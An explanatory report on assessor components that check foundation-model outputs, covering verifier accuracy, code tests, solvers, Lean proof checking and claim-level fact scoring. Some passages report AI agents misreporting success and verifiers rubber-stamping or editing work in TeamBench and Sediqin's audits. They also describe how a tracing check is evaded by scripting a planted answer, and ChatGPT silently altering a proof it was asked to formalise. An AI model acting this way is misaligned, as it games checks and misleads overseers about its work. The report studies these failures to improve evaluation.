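# Assessor Agents That Check the Outputs of Foundation Models

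## What an assessor is and where it sits in an AI system

An assessor is a component of an AI system that judges whether another component's output is good enough to use. The other component is usually a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. The language models behind chatbots and coding agents are familiar examples. A person asks a question, the model drafts an answer, and the assessor examines the draft before anyone relies on it. An assessor may be a second language model, a program that runs tests, a logic engine or a human reader. Many papers call it a "verifier". The IBM Research survey *Foundation Model Sherpas* (Bhattacharjya, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls it an assessor and lists it among five roles that help a foundation model do its work.

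### Why the output needs a separate check

Foundation models need a check partly because of how they learn. In pretraining, the first stage, developers fit a model to a large body of text until it reproduces the patterns of that text. A false date can match those patterns because it has the same form as a true one. Bhattacharjya and colleagues also point out that this training objective does not guarantee that an output suits a particular user's task.

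It would be natural to blame mistakes in the training text, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that even error-free text leads to errors. Their proof connects writing to judging. Take all plausible strings and divide them into a valid set V and an error set E. Now set a classification test in which half the items are valid strings from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test: label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The two error rates then obey

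generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, a quantity the authors argue is small after pretraining. Birthdays show the bound at work. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern in the text helps with a birthday that it never mentions. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain. Most benchmarks, however, award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than an abstention, and developers tune their models to those benchmarks.

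This result suggests that judging is in one sense easier than generating, because generating a valid answer implicitly requires deciding whether each candidate is valid. An assessor can therefore be useful even when no better generator is available. But if it learned from the same text as the generator, it has no more information about an arbitrary fact the text left out. To check such a fact, it needs an outside source, such as a record to compare the answer against.

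### The sherpas framework

The "sherpas" of the IBM survey are agents that guide a foundation model through a task. They may be people, machines or a mixture, and in most of the systems that the survey covers they are really just modules of a larger program. They fill five roles:

- Updaters change the model itself or the way it produces text, for example by further training on labelled examples, or by editing its internal weights to correct an outdated fact.
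- Prompt assistants prepare the input. They write instructions, add worked examples, or split a task into several calls to the model.
- Assessors evaluate what comes out.
- Knowledge curators supply reference material from databases, document collections or knowledge graphs (stores of facts in the form of linked entities).
- Orchestrators manage the workflow and determine which component runs next.

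The roles depend on one another. An assessor that checks facts needs a curator to provide the facts. The survey also pairs assessors with "explainers", because a user in a critical application may want to see both the verdict and the database record behind it.

An assessor evaluates a stated attribute of the output. Bhattacharjya and colleagues say this attribute should matter to the user's values for the task, be clearly defined, and be measurable. These requirements conflict more than the researchers acknowledge in their survey. Fluency is easy to measure through perplexity, a score of how predictable a text is to a language model, but a fluent answer can be false. Factuality matters a lot to most users, but measuring it takes a trustworthy reference, which users often lack.

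The survey's attributes cover language quality (fluency, coherence, relevance, ambiguity), task success (whether generated code executes, whether a partial solution is making progress) and trustworthiness (harmfulness, bias, factuality, consistency, uncertainty, hallucination). Consistency means giving the same answer when a question is reworded, while factuality means agreeing with the truth, so a model that repeats one mistake under every wording is consistent but not factual. Estimates of uncertainty can come from the model's stated confidence or from indirect signs, such as how much its answers vary. Hallucination covers output that conflicts with the user's input, the model's earlier output, or established facts. The rest of this report focuses on correctness and reliability, since harmfulness and bias raise separate questions.

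The framework also sorts assessors by where the judgement comes from. "Human" assessment is feedback from people. "Verbal" assessment is a direct judgement from a foundation model, in words or as a score. "Formal" assessment uses formal reasoning, such as logic or probabilistic inference. The survey's table of systems has an example of each:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that ChatGPT made famous, people supply a binary reward for the model's outputs, and an updater fine-tunes the model on it. The source is human.
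- Tree of Thoughts, a method for multi-step problems, has a language model propose intermediate steps and then rate whether each partial solution could still lead to an answer. The attribute is progress and the source is verbal.
- ConCoRD collects candidate answers to several related questions and computes, in a probabilistic model, how compatible they are with one another. The attribute is consistency and the source is formal.

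Bhattacharjya and colleagues consider verbal assessors less credible than formal ones and hope that formal assessors will replace some of them. They offer no measurements to support this ranking. It is plausible for problems that translate cleanly into logic or code, but harder to apply to the many questions that do not.

How a system uses an assessor's judgement depends on its "interaction protocol", the pattern in which the roles work together. The survey names four protocols. In systems that update the model with external knowledge, the judgement goes straight to the updater as a training signal, with hardly any orchestration. In systems that access tools for information retrieval, a factuality check can determine whether the system searches again. In systems that explore dynamic prompts, the assessor scores each intermediate state of a search, and the orchestrator pursues the promising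 ones. Systems that integrate external reasoners may build a reasoning engine into the assessor itself, as ConCoRD does.

### One answer, from question to decision

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. Suppose a user asks the same question of a system in which all the roles are present, and ChatGPT's answer is the draft.

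A prompt assistant turns the user's question into an input for the generator, the model whose output is being checked. The generator returns the draft. The assessor splits it into claims to check one at a time, here a title and a year, and requests the library record from the knowledge curator. The record shows a different title and the year 2001, so the assessor rejects the draft, lists the two faults, and attaches the record. In general, an assessor's verdict may be a plain accept or reject, a score, or a list of faults.

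The orchestrator can now send the faults back to the generator for a new draft, withhold the answer, or pass the question to a librarian. If it had asked for five drafts at the start, it could drop this one and look at the others. Developers might later use the stored verdict as training data. It is worth keeping the assessor's verdict separate from the orchestrator's decision, because the right decision also depends on how the answer will be used. An answer that is 70% likely to be correct may be fine as a film recommendation but unacceptable as a drug dose.

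If a second language model without the library record replaced the assessor, the diagram of roles would look almost the same, but the model might well accept a title and year that are plausible for a computer scientist.

In working systems, a single assessor can carry out most of this sequence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes one that examines the finished runs of AI agents. An ordinary deterministic program coordinates the process and calls language models in six roles. Together, these roles extract the claims in a run, turn them into checks, carry out the checks and review the evidence. The verdict comes with the checks, the source of the evidence and anything left unresolved. On 445 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for agents, the assessor was more accurate than the strongest rival that used a language model directly as the verifier. In one case, the benchmark had rewarded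 a program that broke the acceptance condition printed in the task, and the assessor's verdict included a counterexample that anyone could run. The survey's three sources of assessment are hard to separate in this kind of design, because language models plan the checks and running code can supply the evidence.

### How often the verdicts are right

The sherpas framework classifies roles but does not measure how well any assessor performs. Measuring performance requires a set of answers whose correctness is already known, and three quantities. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the assessor accepts. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) call the two acceptance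 rates the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, provide real counts. They split software and data tasks among three language-model agents. A Planner read the full requirements, an Executor did the work, and a Verifier read the requirements and the Executor's evidence and then passed or failed the result. Operating-system permissions held each agent to its role, and a fixed script graded the final work independently. For 1,083 runs there was both a verdict and a grade:

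| | Script passes the work | Script fails the work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 285 | 384 | 669 |
| Verifier rejects | 20 | 394 | 414 |
| Total | 305 | 778 | 1,083 |

The true acceptance rate is 285 out of 305, or 93%. The false acceptance rate is 384 out of 778, or 49%. Precision is 285 out of 669, or 43%, so a user who relied on accepted work would have received failing work more often than not. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the Verifiers' verdicts matched the script in 63% of runs, while a rule that rejected everything would have matched it in 72% and released no work.

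Still, the verdicts carried some information, since 43% of the accepted work passed the script, compared with 28% of all the work. Lu and colleagues call this difference of about 14 percentage points the "verifier gain", which is the assessor's precision minus the generator's accuracy. It estimates how much accuracy would improve if the system kept drawing new answers until the assessor accepted one. They tested the estimate on 144 pairings of 12 language models, and it tracked the real improvement more closely with ten attempts allowed than with three.

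Precision belongs to the pair of generator and assessor together. If p is the share of the generator's answers that are correct, T the true acceptance rate and F the false acceptance rate, then

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If the generator were right 80% of the time instead of 28%, and the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same, precision would rise from 43% to 88% even though the assessor was no better. In practice, the acceptance rates would probably change too. Lu and colleagues found that models that solve problems well are more likely to accept wrong answers when those answers come from themselves or their own model family.

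The 49% false acceptance rate excludes another 942 runs that produced no valid verdict because of software errors, timeouts or unfinished turns. Counting those runs as rejections of failing work lowers the rate to 22%. The Verifiers were compact models. GPT-5.4 Mini accepted 36% of failing work, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 60% and Gemini-3 Flash accepted 77%. They could only read the Executor's logs, not run tests. Kim and colleagues found that some approved the work without inspecting the evidence, while others repeated the Executor's claim that the job was complete. In a separate comparison on 155 tasks, removing the Verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. Gemini-3 Flash filled every role in that comparison, so the result is stronger evidence about a lenient assessor than about assessors in general.

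In the same experiments, Kim and colleagues also ran teams whose roles were defined only in the prompt, with no permissions to enforce them. These teams' pass rates were statistically indistinguishable from those of the enforced teams, but their Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times, compared with 72 times under enforcement. Calling an agent an assessor therefore does little to guarantee that it will act as a separate check, because it may rewrite the work and then approve it.

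### Assessor models, which predict success before there is an answer

In an older use that is easy to confuse with this one, an assessor is a model that estimates how likely an AI system is to succeed on a question, without seeing the system's answer. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) introduced the "assessor model" in *Training on the Test Set*. It estimates the probability of a result r for a system with profile π in a situation μ, written R̂(r | π, μ). The model learns from the system's past test results, and they proposed that every deployed AI system should come with one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines an assessor as an external model that predicts performance from features of the individual task, without running the system.

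*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes "anticipative" predictors, which work before the system runs, from "reactive" ones, such as content filters and verifiers, which work on its output. The assessors in the sherpas framework are reactive, and this report uses "assessor" in that sense from here on. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessor models, requires its entries to be anticipative, so they may not use the language model's outputs. Predicting before the model answers saves the computation it would spend on questions it would get wrong, and prevents persuasive wording in an answer from swaying the prediction. Entries may still use the model's internal activations as it reads the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses those activations to predict success on mathematics and coding problems before the model generates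 any output.

An assessor that doesn't see the model's answer can be less accurate as a result, as an early experiment on GPT-3 shows. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes how Zhou and colleagues in 2022 trained a small assessor model to predict where four versions of GPT-3 would fail at reformatting messy data. They discarded every question with a predicted chance of success below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers, raising the share of correct answers among those that remained from 55.2% to 69.2%. The true acceptance rate was therefore 98.5% and the false acceptance rate 54%. GPT-3's own confidence, available only after running it, was a somewhat better predictor. For the largest version, its Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better) was 0.096, against 0.125 for the assessor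 model.

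## Checks by running, calculating or proving

The Verifiers in TeamBench accepted 49% of failing work, partly because they could only read about it. An assessor can also reach its verdict by a fixed procedure, such as running a program or checking a proof, so that persuasive wording in the answer doesn't affect the result. Four kinds of check work this way: format and constraint checks, tests that run code, solvers that work on a logical translation, and proof checkers. They are listed roughly in order of how much a pass rules out, from least to most.

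A small task can illustrate all four. A user asks for a function that returns whether a given year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. The generator returns a function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4, so it wrongly reports 1900 and 2100 as leap years.

### Format, constraints and arithmetic

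A format check compares the output with a description of the form it should have, such as a list of the fields a file must contain. The leap-year function passes if it runs and returns true or false. Passing guarantees that the next program in the system can use the output, but not that the output is correct. A constraint check goes slightly further by comparing the content with a stated limit, such as a travel plan's total cost with the budget.

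Failing a format check is also weak evidence of a wrong answer. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) divides the checks inside benchmark graders into "critical" checks on the content of the work, "process" checks on whether a rule about method was followed, and "administrative" checks on the packaging. A file that lacks a required key fails an administrative check even though the work in it may be correct. An orchestrator that knows which kind of check failed can ask for the file again instead of discarding the answer.

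Arithmetic is another part of an answer that a program can check exactly. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) uses such checks to help small language models judge solutions to mathematics problems. The model reads a candidate solution and writes code for its calculations, an interpreter runs the code, and the model compares the result with the solution. A mismatch sets the candidate's score to 0 and a match leaves it unchanged, so the model's own ratings decide only among solutions with sound arithmetic. When a Llama model with 1 billion parameters verified sums of three-digit numbers, its accuracy fell sharply as the sums got longer, but running code largely prevented the fall. With the code check and the model's rating combined, a 1-billion-parameter model choosing among several of its own solutions outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark.

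The guarantee covers only the calculation. If a solution adds 237 and 321 apples and gets 558, the interpreter can confirm the sum, but not that the question called for addition.

### Running code against tests

A test suite is a list of inputs with the output expected for each. The assessor runs the program on every input and compares the results. Suppose the leap-year function faces the four tests in the first rows of this table:

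| Year | Correct answer | Function returns | In the test suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not a leap year | not a leap year | yes |
| 2024 | leap year | leap year | yes |
| 2026 | not a leap year | not a leap year | yes |
| 2000 | leap year | leap year | yes |
| 1900 | not a leap year | leap year | no |

A function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year can pass every test in a suite and still be wrong. The suite's author may have included 2000 to cover century years, but 2000 is divisible by 400, so the faulty rule and the correct rule both make it a leap year. The rules disagree on only three years in every 400, and a suite of 100 randomly chosen years would miss the fault 47% of the time. A pass guarantees only that the program gave the expected outputs on the tested inputs in that run.

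Tests can also reject correct programs. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used test suites to grade thousands of generated solutions. They found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, had "flaky" suites, which gave different results when run repeatedly on the same solution. Some occasionally failed the benchmark's own reference solution. Two issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a solution that did not sort its output passed on some runs and failed on others.

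The second kind of error turned up in CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. Brown and colleagues ran its test suites on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. In 35 of the 122 problems they could check, at least one such solution failed. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the suite accepts only one. In other cases, the dataset's makers generated tests by altering existing inputs in ways that broke the problem's rules, for example by supplying a zero where the description specifies a positive number.

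Missing tests raise an assessor's false acceptance rate, and faulty tests lower its true acceptance rate. The figures from Brown and colleagues don't measure either rate directly, because they count problems with defective tests rather than wrongly judged answers. Removing the problems with flaky tests barely changed their overall results on SWE-bench Lite. Test errors matter more when a system draws many answers and keeps whichever one passes.

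Later audits found that such faults persist. Sediqin and colleagues cite BenchGuard, a 2026 system by Tu and colleagues that audits benchmarks automatically. It found test suites that reject correct solutions, and Tu and colleagues concluded that the limits of the graders increasingly dominate benchmark scores. Sediqin and colleagues also cite an analysis of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent's score varied by up to 6 percentage points depending on which run the analysts picked.

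### How many recorded passes hold up

Sediqin and colleagues went on to audit individual passes. They used two benchmarks that grade by script: Agents' Last Exam, which sets long professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line. Each benchmark had its own set of five AI agents, and only two agents were in both sets. To each recorded pass they applied four checks:

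- Rerun the benchmark's own grader on the saved output and see whether it confirms the pass.
- Trace where the values in the answer came from. A value counts as earned if it appears in the output of a command that the agent ran. If it appears nowhere, or the agent typed it in by hand, a language model votes three times on whether the agent skipped the work.
- Compare the agent's closing claim of success with the result of the regrading.
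- Run the task five times and see whether the score stays in the same band.

The agents' passes failed these checks in different proportions on the two benchmarks. One pass can fail several checks, so the rows overlap:

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Regrading did not confirm the pass | 34 | 24 |
| Answer not traced to real work | 31 | 19 |
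| Serious false claim by the agent | 7 | 12 |
| Score changed band over five runs | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

The 22.6% figure is the share of passing answers that cleared every check, not the share that were correct. A score that changes between runs is a reason to doubt the agent's next attempt, but the file already saved may be fine. A number can also be correct without any computation behind it. The regrading row includes tasks whose grader could not run offline, and excluding them raises the share that cleared every check to 25.7%.

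The audit is more informative about how reliably the agent passes a task. In a larger set of repeated runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts but only 12 of them every time. A single pass on the benchmark would not show whether a task was one of those 12.

Little of the result depends on a language model's judgment. Regrading and repetition alone rejected 50 of the 65 passes that failed the checks on Agents' Last Exam, and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench. The tracing check, which does use a model, usually misses a planted answer if a script wrote it. Sediqin and colleagues planted reference answers in runs that the check had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs when no executed code contained the answer, but only 2 of 45 when a script had written it. An agent can therefore cheat by putting the answer in a script and printing it.

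### Translating an answer into logic

Tests try inputs one at a time, whereas a solver can reason about all of them together. A solver is a program that takes logical formulas and either finds values that make them all true or establishes that no such values exist. To check the leap-year function, someone writes down the function's rule and the calendar's rule and gives the solver a formula that is true when they disagree:

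(4 divides y) ≠ (4 divides y, and either 100 does not divide y or 400 does)

The solver can return y = 1900, a counterexample that anyone can check by hand. If the generator repairs the function, the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which means the function and the rule agree on every year. No list of tests could guarantee this agreement for every possible function. However, solvers handle only some kinds of problem well, and they may run out of time or return "unknown" on a hard one.

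Ordinary text has to be translated into formal logic before a solver can check it. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes the usual pipeline for keeping a chatbot within a company's policy. A language model translates the text into SMT-LIB, a standard notation for logical formulas, and a solver such as Z3 works on the translation.

Suppose the policy says that full-time staff may take parental leave after 12 months of service. A full-time employee with 8 months asks about it, and the chatbot drafts the reply "You are eligible". The solver tests whether the policy rules, the facts about the employee and the claim in the reply can all be true together, and then whether the rules and facts can be true while the claim is false. If the translated rule is "eligible if and only if full-time with at least 12 months", the claim contradicts the policy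 and the assessor rejects it. If the translator writes "if" instead of "if and only if", the rule no longer excludes anyone, so both combinations are possible and the verdict is "undetermined". The solver works correctly in both cases, and the verdicts differ only because the translations do.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a check of this type under the name Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* defines a policy as a set of formal logic rules with a schema of the variables they use. Foundation models translate the conversation into premises and claims, and the service tests the claims against the rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service returns findings to the application, which can serve the answer, rewrite it or ask the user to clarify. In the sherpas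 framework's terms, AWS supplies the assessor and the customer supplies the orchestrator.

In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" and claimed an accuracy of up to 99%. The guarantee can cover only what happens after text is translated into formal logic. In AWS's documentation, *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation* includes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each translation, and AWS advises customers to test translation accuracy with sample questions and answers before deployment. The cloud consultancy tecRacer examined the service in *The cure?* (2025) and called the matter "complicated".

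Independent studies of similar systems suggest that translating rules from words into logic is the weak point. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), language models explained formal rules about who may access which resources, then rebuilt the rules from their own explanations. The rebuilt rules were often not equivalent to the originals. The models were better at describing formal rules in words than at turning words into formal rules, which is what a policy checker needs them to do. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) found that translation into logic brought large gains on objective policies, but that errors in extracting the facts limited the benefit on subjective ones. For example, a solver can apply a rule about messages meant to cause harm only after something else has judged whether a particular message is meant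 to.

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a general design for planning systems that also pairs a flexible generator with a strict checker. A language model proposes a plan, and a bank of external critics examines it. If the plan is in a formal planning language, a critic can simulate the actions in order, checking that the conditions for each action hold before it happens and that the final state meets the goal. Critics report any faults to the model, which tries again. A plan that passes is sure to work in the formal description of the task, but it may still fail in practice if that description omits a relevant detail, such as the size of a truck's fuel tank.

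Developers can also translate the policy into code once, in advance. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model reads a policy, writes a small program to check each rule, and specifies when to run each program. To guard against bugs in these programs, the model writes a formal specification of the rules and then proves in Lean, a proof-checking language, that the programs match it. The remaining risk is that the specification misstates the policy.

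### Checking a proof

Lean takes a formal statement and a formal proof of it. A core program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic, definitions and earlier results. For the leap-year function, the statement would be that the function returns the same result as the calendar's rule for every year. A solver is limited to fairly tractable problems because it has to find its own argument. A proof checker receives the proof from the generator, so it can check proofs from almost any area of mathematics, however the generator found them. If the kernel is sound, a pass guarantees that the statement follows from the axioms.

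Checking proofs by computer allows people to rely on proofs that nobody could read. Mathematicians spent decades proving that their list of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, was complete. The proof covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a complete version in Lean. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days.

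The work also checked the published proof. Most of the problems that Axiom found were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. A published argument for it was flawed, but the theorem is true, as Cook notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026). Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* how they proved it by another route. Because the kernel accepts no step without a proof, formalization can reveal gaps that a reader might pass over when the conclusion looks right.

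Users still have to trust the kernel and the way they run it. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to exploit the system, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For honest work, the tick marks in the editor are usually enough, although they appear even when a proof relies on an earlier result whose proof is only a placeholder. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes such placeholders. For untrusted proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the statement to be proved in a separate file. Comparator then builds the proof in an isolated environment, checks it again with one or more kernels, and confirms that it proves the user's statement.

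In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers had a fix one hour after receiving a minimal example. The proof had also passed nanoda, a separately written kernel, because Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug.

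Experts drew different lessons from this. Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival system Isabelle, pointed out that many proof assistants have had such bugs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he also doubted the value of second checkers because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura, Lean's creator, replied in effect that fooling both programs had taken two separate bugs, one of them already fixed. An AI system from OpenAI then found several more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from submitted proofs, but they show that a second kernel can catch what the first misses. By October, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean came with four additional kernels. Claude models had written one of them and proved it consistent,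 under close human supervision.

### The translation gap

Even a bug-free kernel would check a proof only against the statement it receives. If that statement differs from what the user meant, a valid proof can fail to show what the user wanted. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk" and leave it to the human user to manage. In the leap-year example, a generator that omitted the century exception from the function could omit it from the formal rule too. It could then prove that the faulty function matches the faulty rule, and Lean would accept the proof.

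Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example of a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type of natural numbers, but in Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The formal statement is therefore false, so Lean would reject any proof of it. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a proof of it.

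An expert can spot the zero at a glance, but other statements depend on many definitions. According to Xena, the formal statement of Axiom's classification theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it, since an error in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is good evidence, but it is an inference that the kernel does not check.

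Lean code can also share a paper's title without stating its main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

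A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to translate, even when both have the same conclusion. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a wrong proof, which factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and the result passed. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have accepted a wrong proof.

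Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest result in the Lean code needs five and uses a different series. The Lean code proves the theorem but does not verify every lemma in the paper, so anyone who wants to reuse this lemma has to check it separately. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

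Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in general, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, a classic problem that no program can solve. This rules out a perfect universal translator but does not prevent a person from confirming a particular translation, and developers can make that easier. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems in Chinese, used two models to translate each problem independently and human experts to review the results. The paper warns that both models may still misread a text in the same way.

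## Checks against documents and other evidence

An assessor has to check a biography, a meeting summary or an account of a historical event against something written down, such as an encyclopedia, search results or the user's own files, because it can't run or prove such an answer. It usually splits the answer into atomic claims, which are single statements that it can check separately, and looks for evidence about each one.

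### From an answer to a score

Suppose a user asks how Britain came to use the Gregorian calendar, and the generator replies: "Pope Gregory XIII introduced the Gregorian calendar in 1582. Britain adopted it in 1752, skipping ten days. George II privately disliked the change. It was a sensible reform." An assessor would process this answer in five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. A language model lists the separate statements. The first sentence contains two, one about who introduced the calendar and one about when. The last sentence is an opinion, so a careful extractor leaves it out.
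2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. "Skipping ten days" becomes "Britain skipped ten days when it adopted the Gregorian calendar". Researchers call this step decontextualization.
3. Retrieve evidence. The assessor uses the claim as a query to a search engine or a fixed collection of documents, and keeps the best few passages.
4. Label the claim. A model reads it beside the passages and marks it as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. "Unverifiable" here means that the passages do not settle the matter.
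5. Combine the labels into a score for the whole answer.

The calendar answer yields five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Gregory XIII introduced the Gregorian calendar | Encyclopedias agree | supported |
| The Gregorian calendar dates from 1582 | Encyclopedias agree | supported |
| Britain adopted the Gregorian calendar in 1752 | Encyclopedias agree | supported |
| Britain skipped ten days when it adopted the Gregorian calendar | 14 September came straight after 2 September, a jump of 11 days | contradicted |
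| George II privately disliked the Gregorian calendar | The search finds nothing about his opinion | unverifiable |

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined the score as the share of claims that the source supports, which is 3/5 or 60% here. They assumed that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally, so giving the wrong number of days lowers the score as much as naming the wrong pope.

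This score favours caution, because an answer with a single safe claim gets 100%. Later methods also reward completeness. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, set a target of K supported claims. If P is the share of claims that are supported and S is their number, then

R = min(S/K, 1) and F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 6, the calendar answer has P = 0.6 and R = 0.5, so F₁ is 0.55. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that models produce for that kind of question. They acknowledge that this penalises a short, direct answer when other models write long ones.

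Either score depends on how the assessor splits the answer. If the extractor had kept "It was a sensible reform" as a sixth claim and the assessor had found no support for it, the first score would have dropped from 60% to 50%. The separate labels are often more useful than an overall score, because an orchestrator can use them to send the error about the ten days back for correction, or to remove doubtful claims until the rest meet a guaranteed error rate.

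### Faithful to a document, or true

An answer is faithful to a document if the document supports its claims, and true if those claims match the world. The five steps test only whether an answer is faithful to the evidence the assessor retrieves, so the result helps indicate whether the answer is true only if that evidence is accurate and reasonably complete. Min and colleagues deliberately measured whether Wikipedia supported each claim, arguing that truthfulness should depend on a source that users consider reliable.

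Their data include cases where a claim is faithful to its source but false. PerplexityAI, a search engine built on a language model, wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala "various debut director awards". Wikipedia contained the same statement, citing a news article that did not support it. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia correctly showed that he had won one award.

In the reverse case, PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul*, a Romanian newspaper. Arbore's Wikipedia page does not mention this, and an annotator marked the claim as unsupported, but the newspaper's page confirms it. An assessor that received only Arbore's page could correctly have called the claim unfaithful to that page, but it would have been mistaken to conclude that the claim was false.

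Whether an assessor should check that an output matches its source or that it is true depends on the task. A summary of a contract should report what the contract says, including its mistakes, while an answer to a patient's question about a drug should be true. A citation doesn't guarantee that a sentence matches its source or is true. In PerplexityAI's biographies, 36.0% of the supported sentences carried a citation, as did 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

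### From FActScore to MiniCheck

Min and colleagues first had human annotators check biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. When two annotators labelled the same claims, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which model had written the text. The final scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI.

The researchers then automated the checking. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims from memory, it estimated a score of 82%, compared with the human score of 42.5%. The best automatic versions, which used passages from Wikipedia, came within 2 percentage points of the human scores.

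That 2% is the error in the total, not the error rate on individual claims, and wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in the total. Labelling InstructGPT's claims by coin flip would get half the labels wrong but give an estimate of 50%, only 7.5 points from the human score. The best automatic version also differed between models. One combination of methods came within 2 points of the human score for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but missed PerplexityAI's by 10.

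SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It also added a step that rewrites vague claims and another that discards irrelevant ones. However, it still tried to extract every statement, including some that didn't need checking. Song and colleagues found that SAFE produced claims such as "3.2 is a number" and split one description of the Longwood House museum into four overlapping claims. This repetition distorts the score because one fact counts several times.

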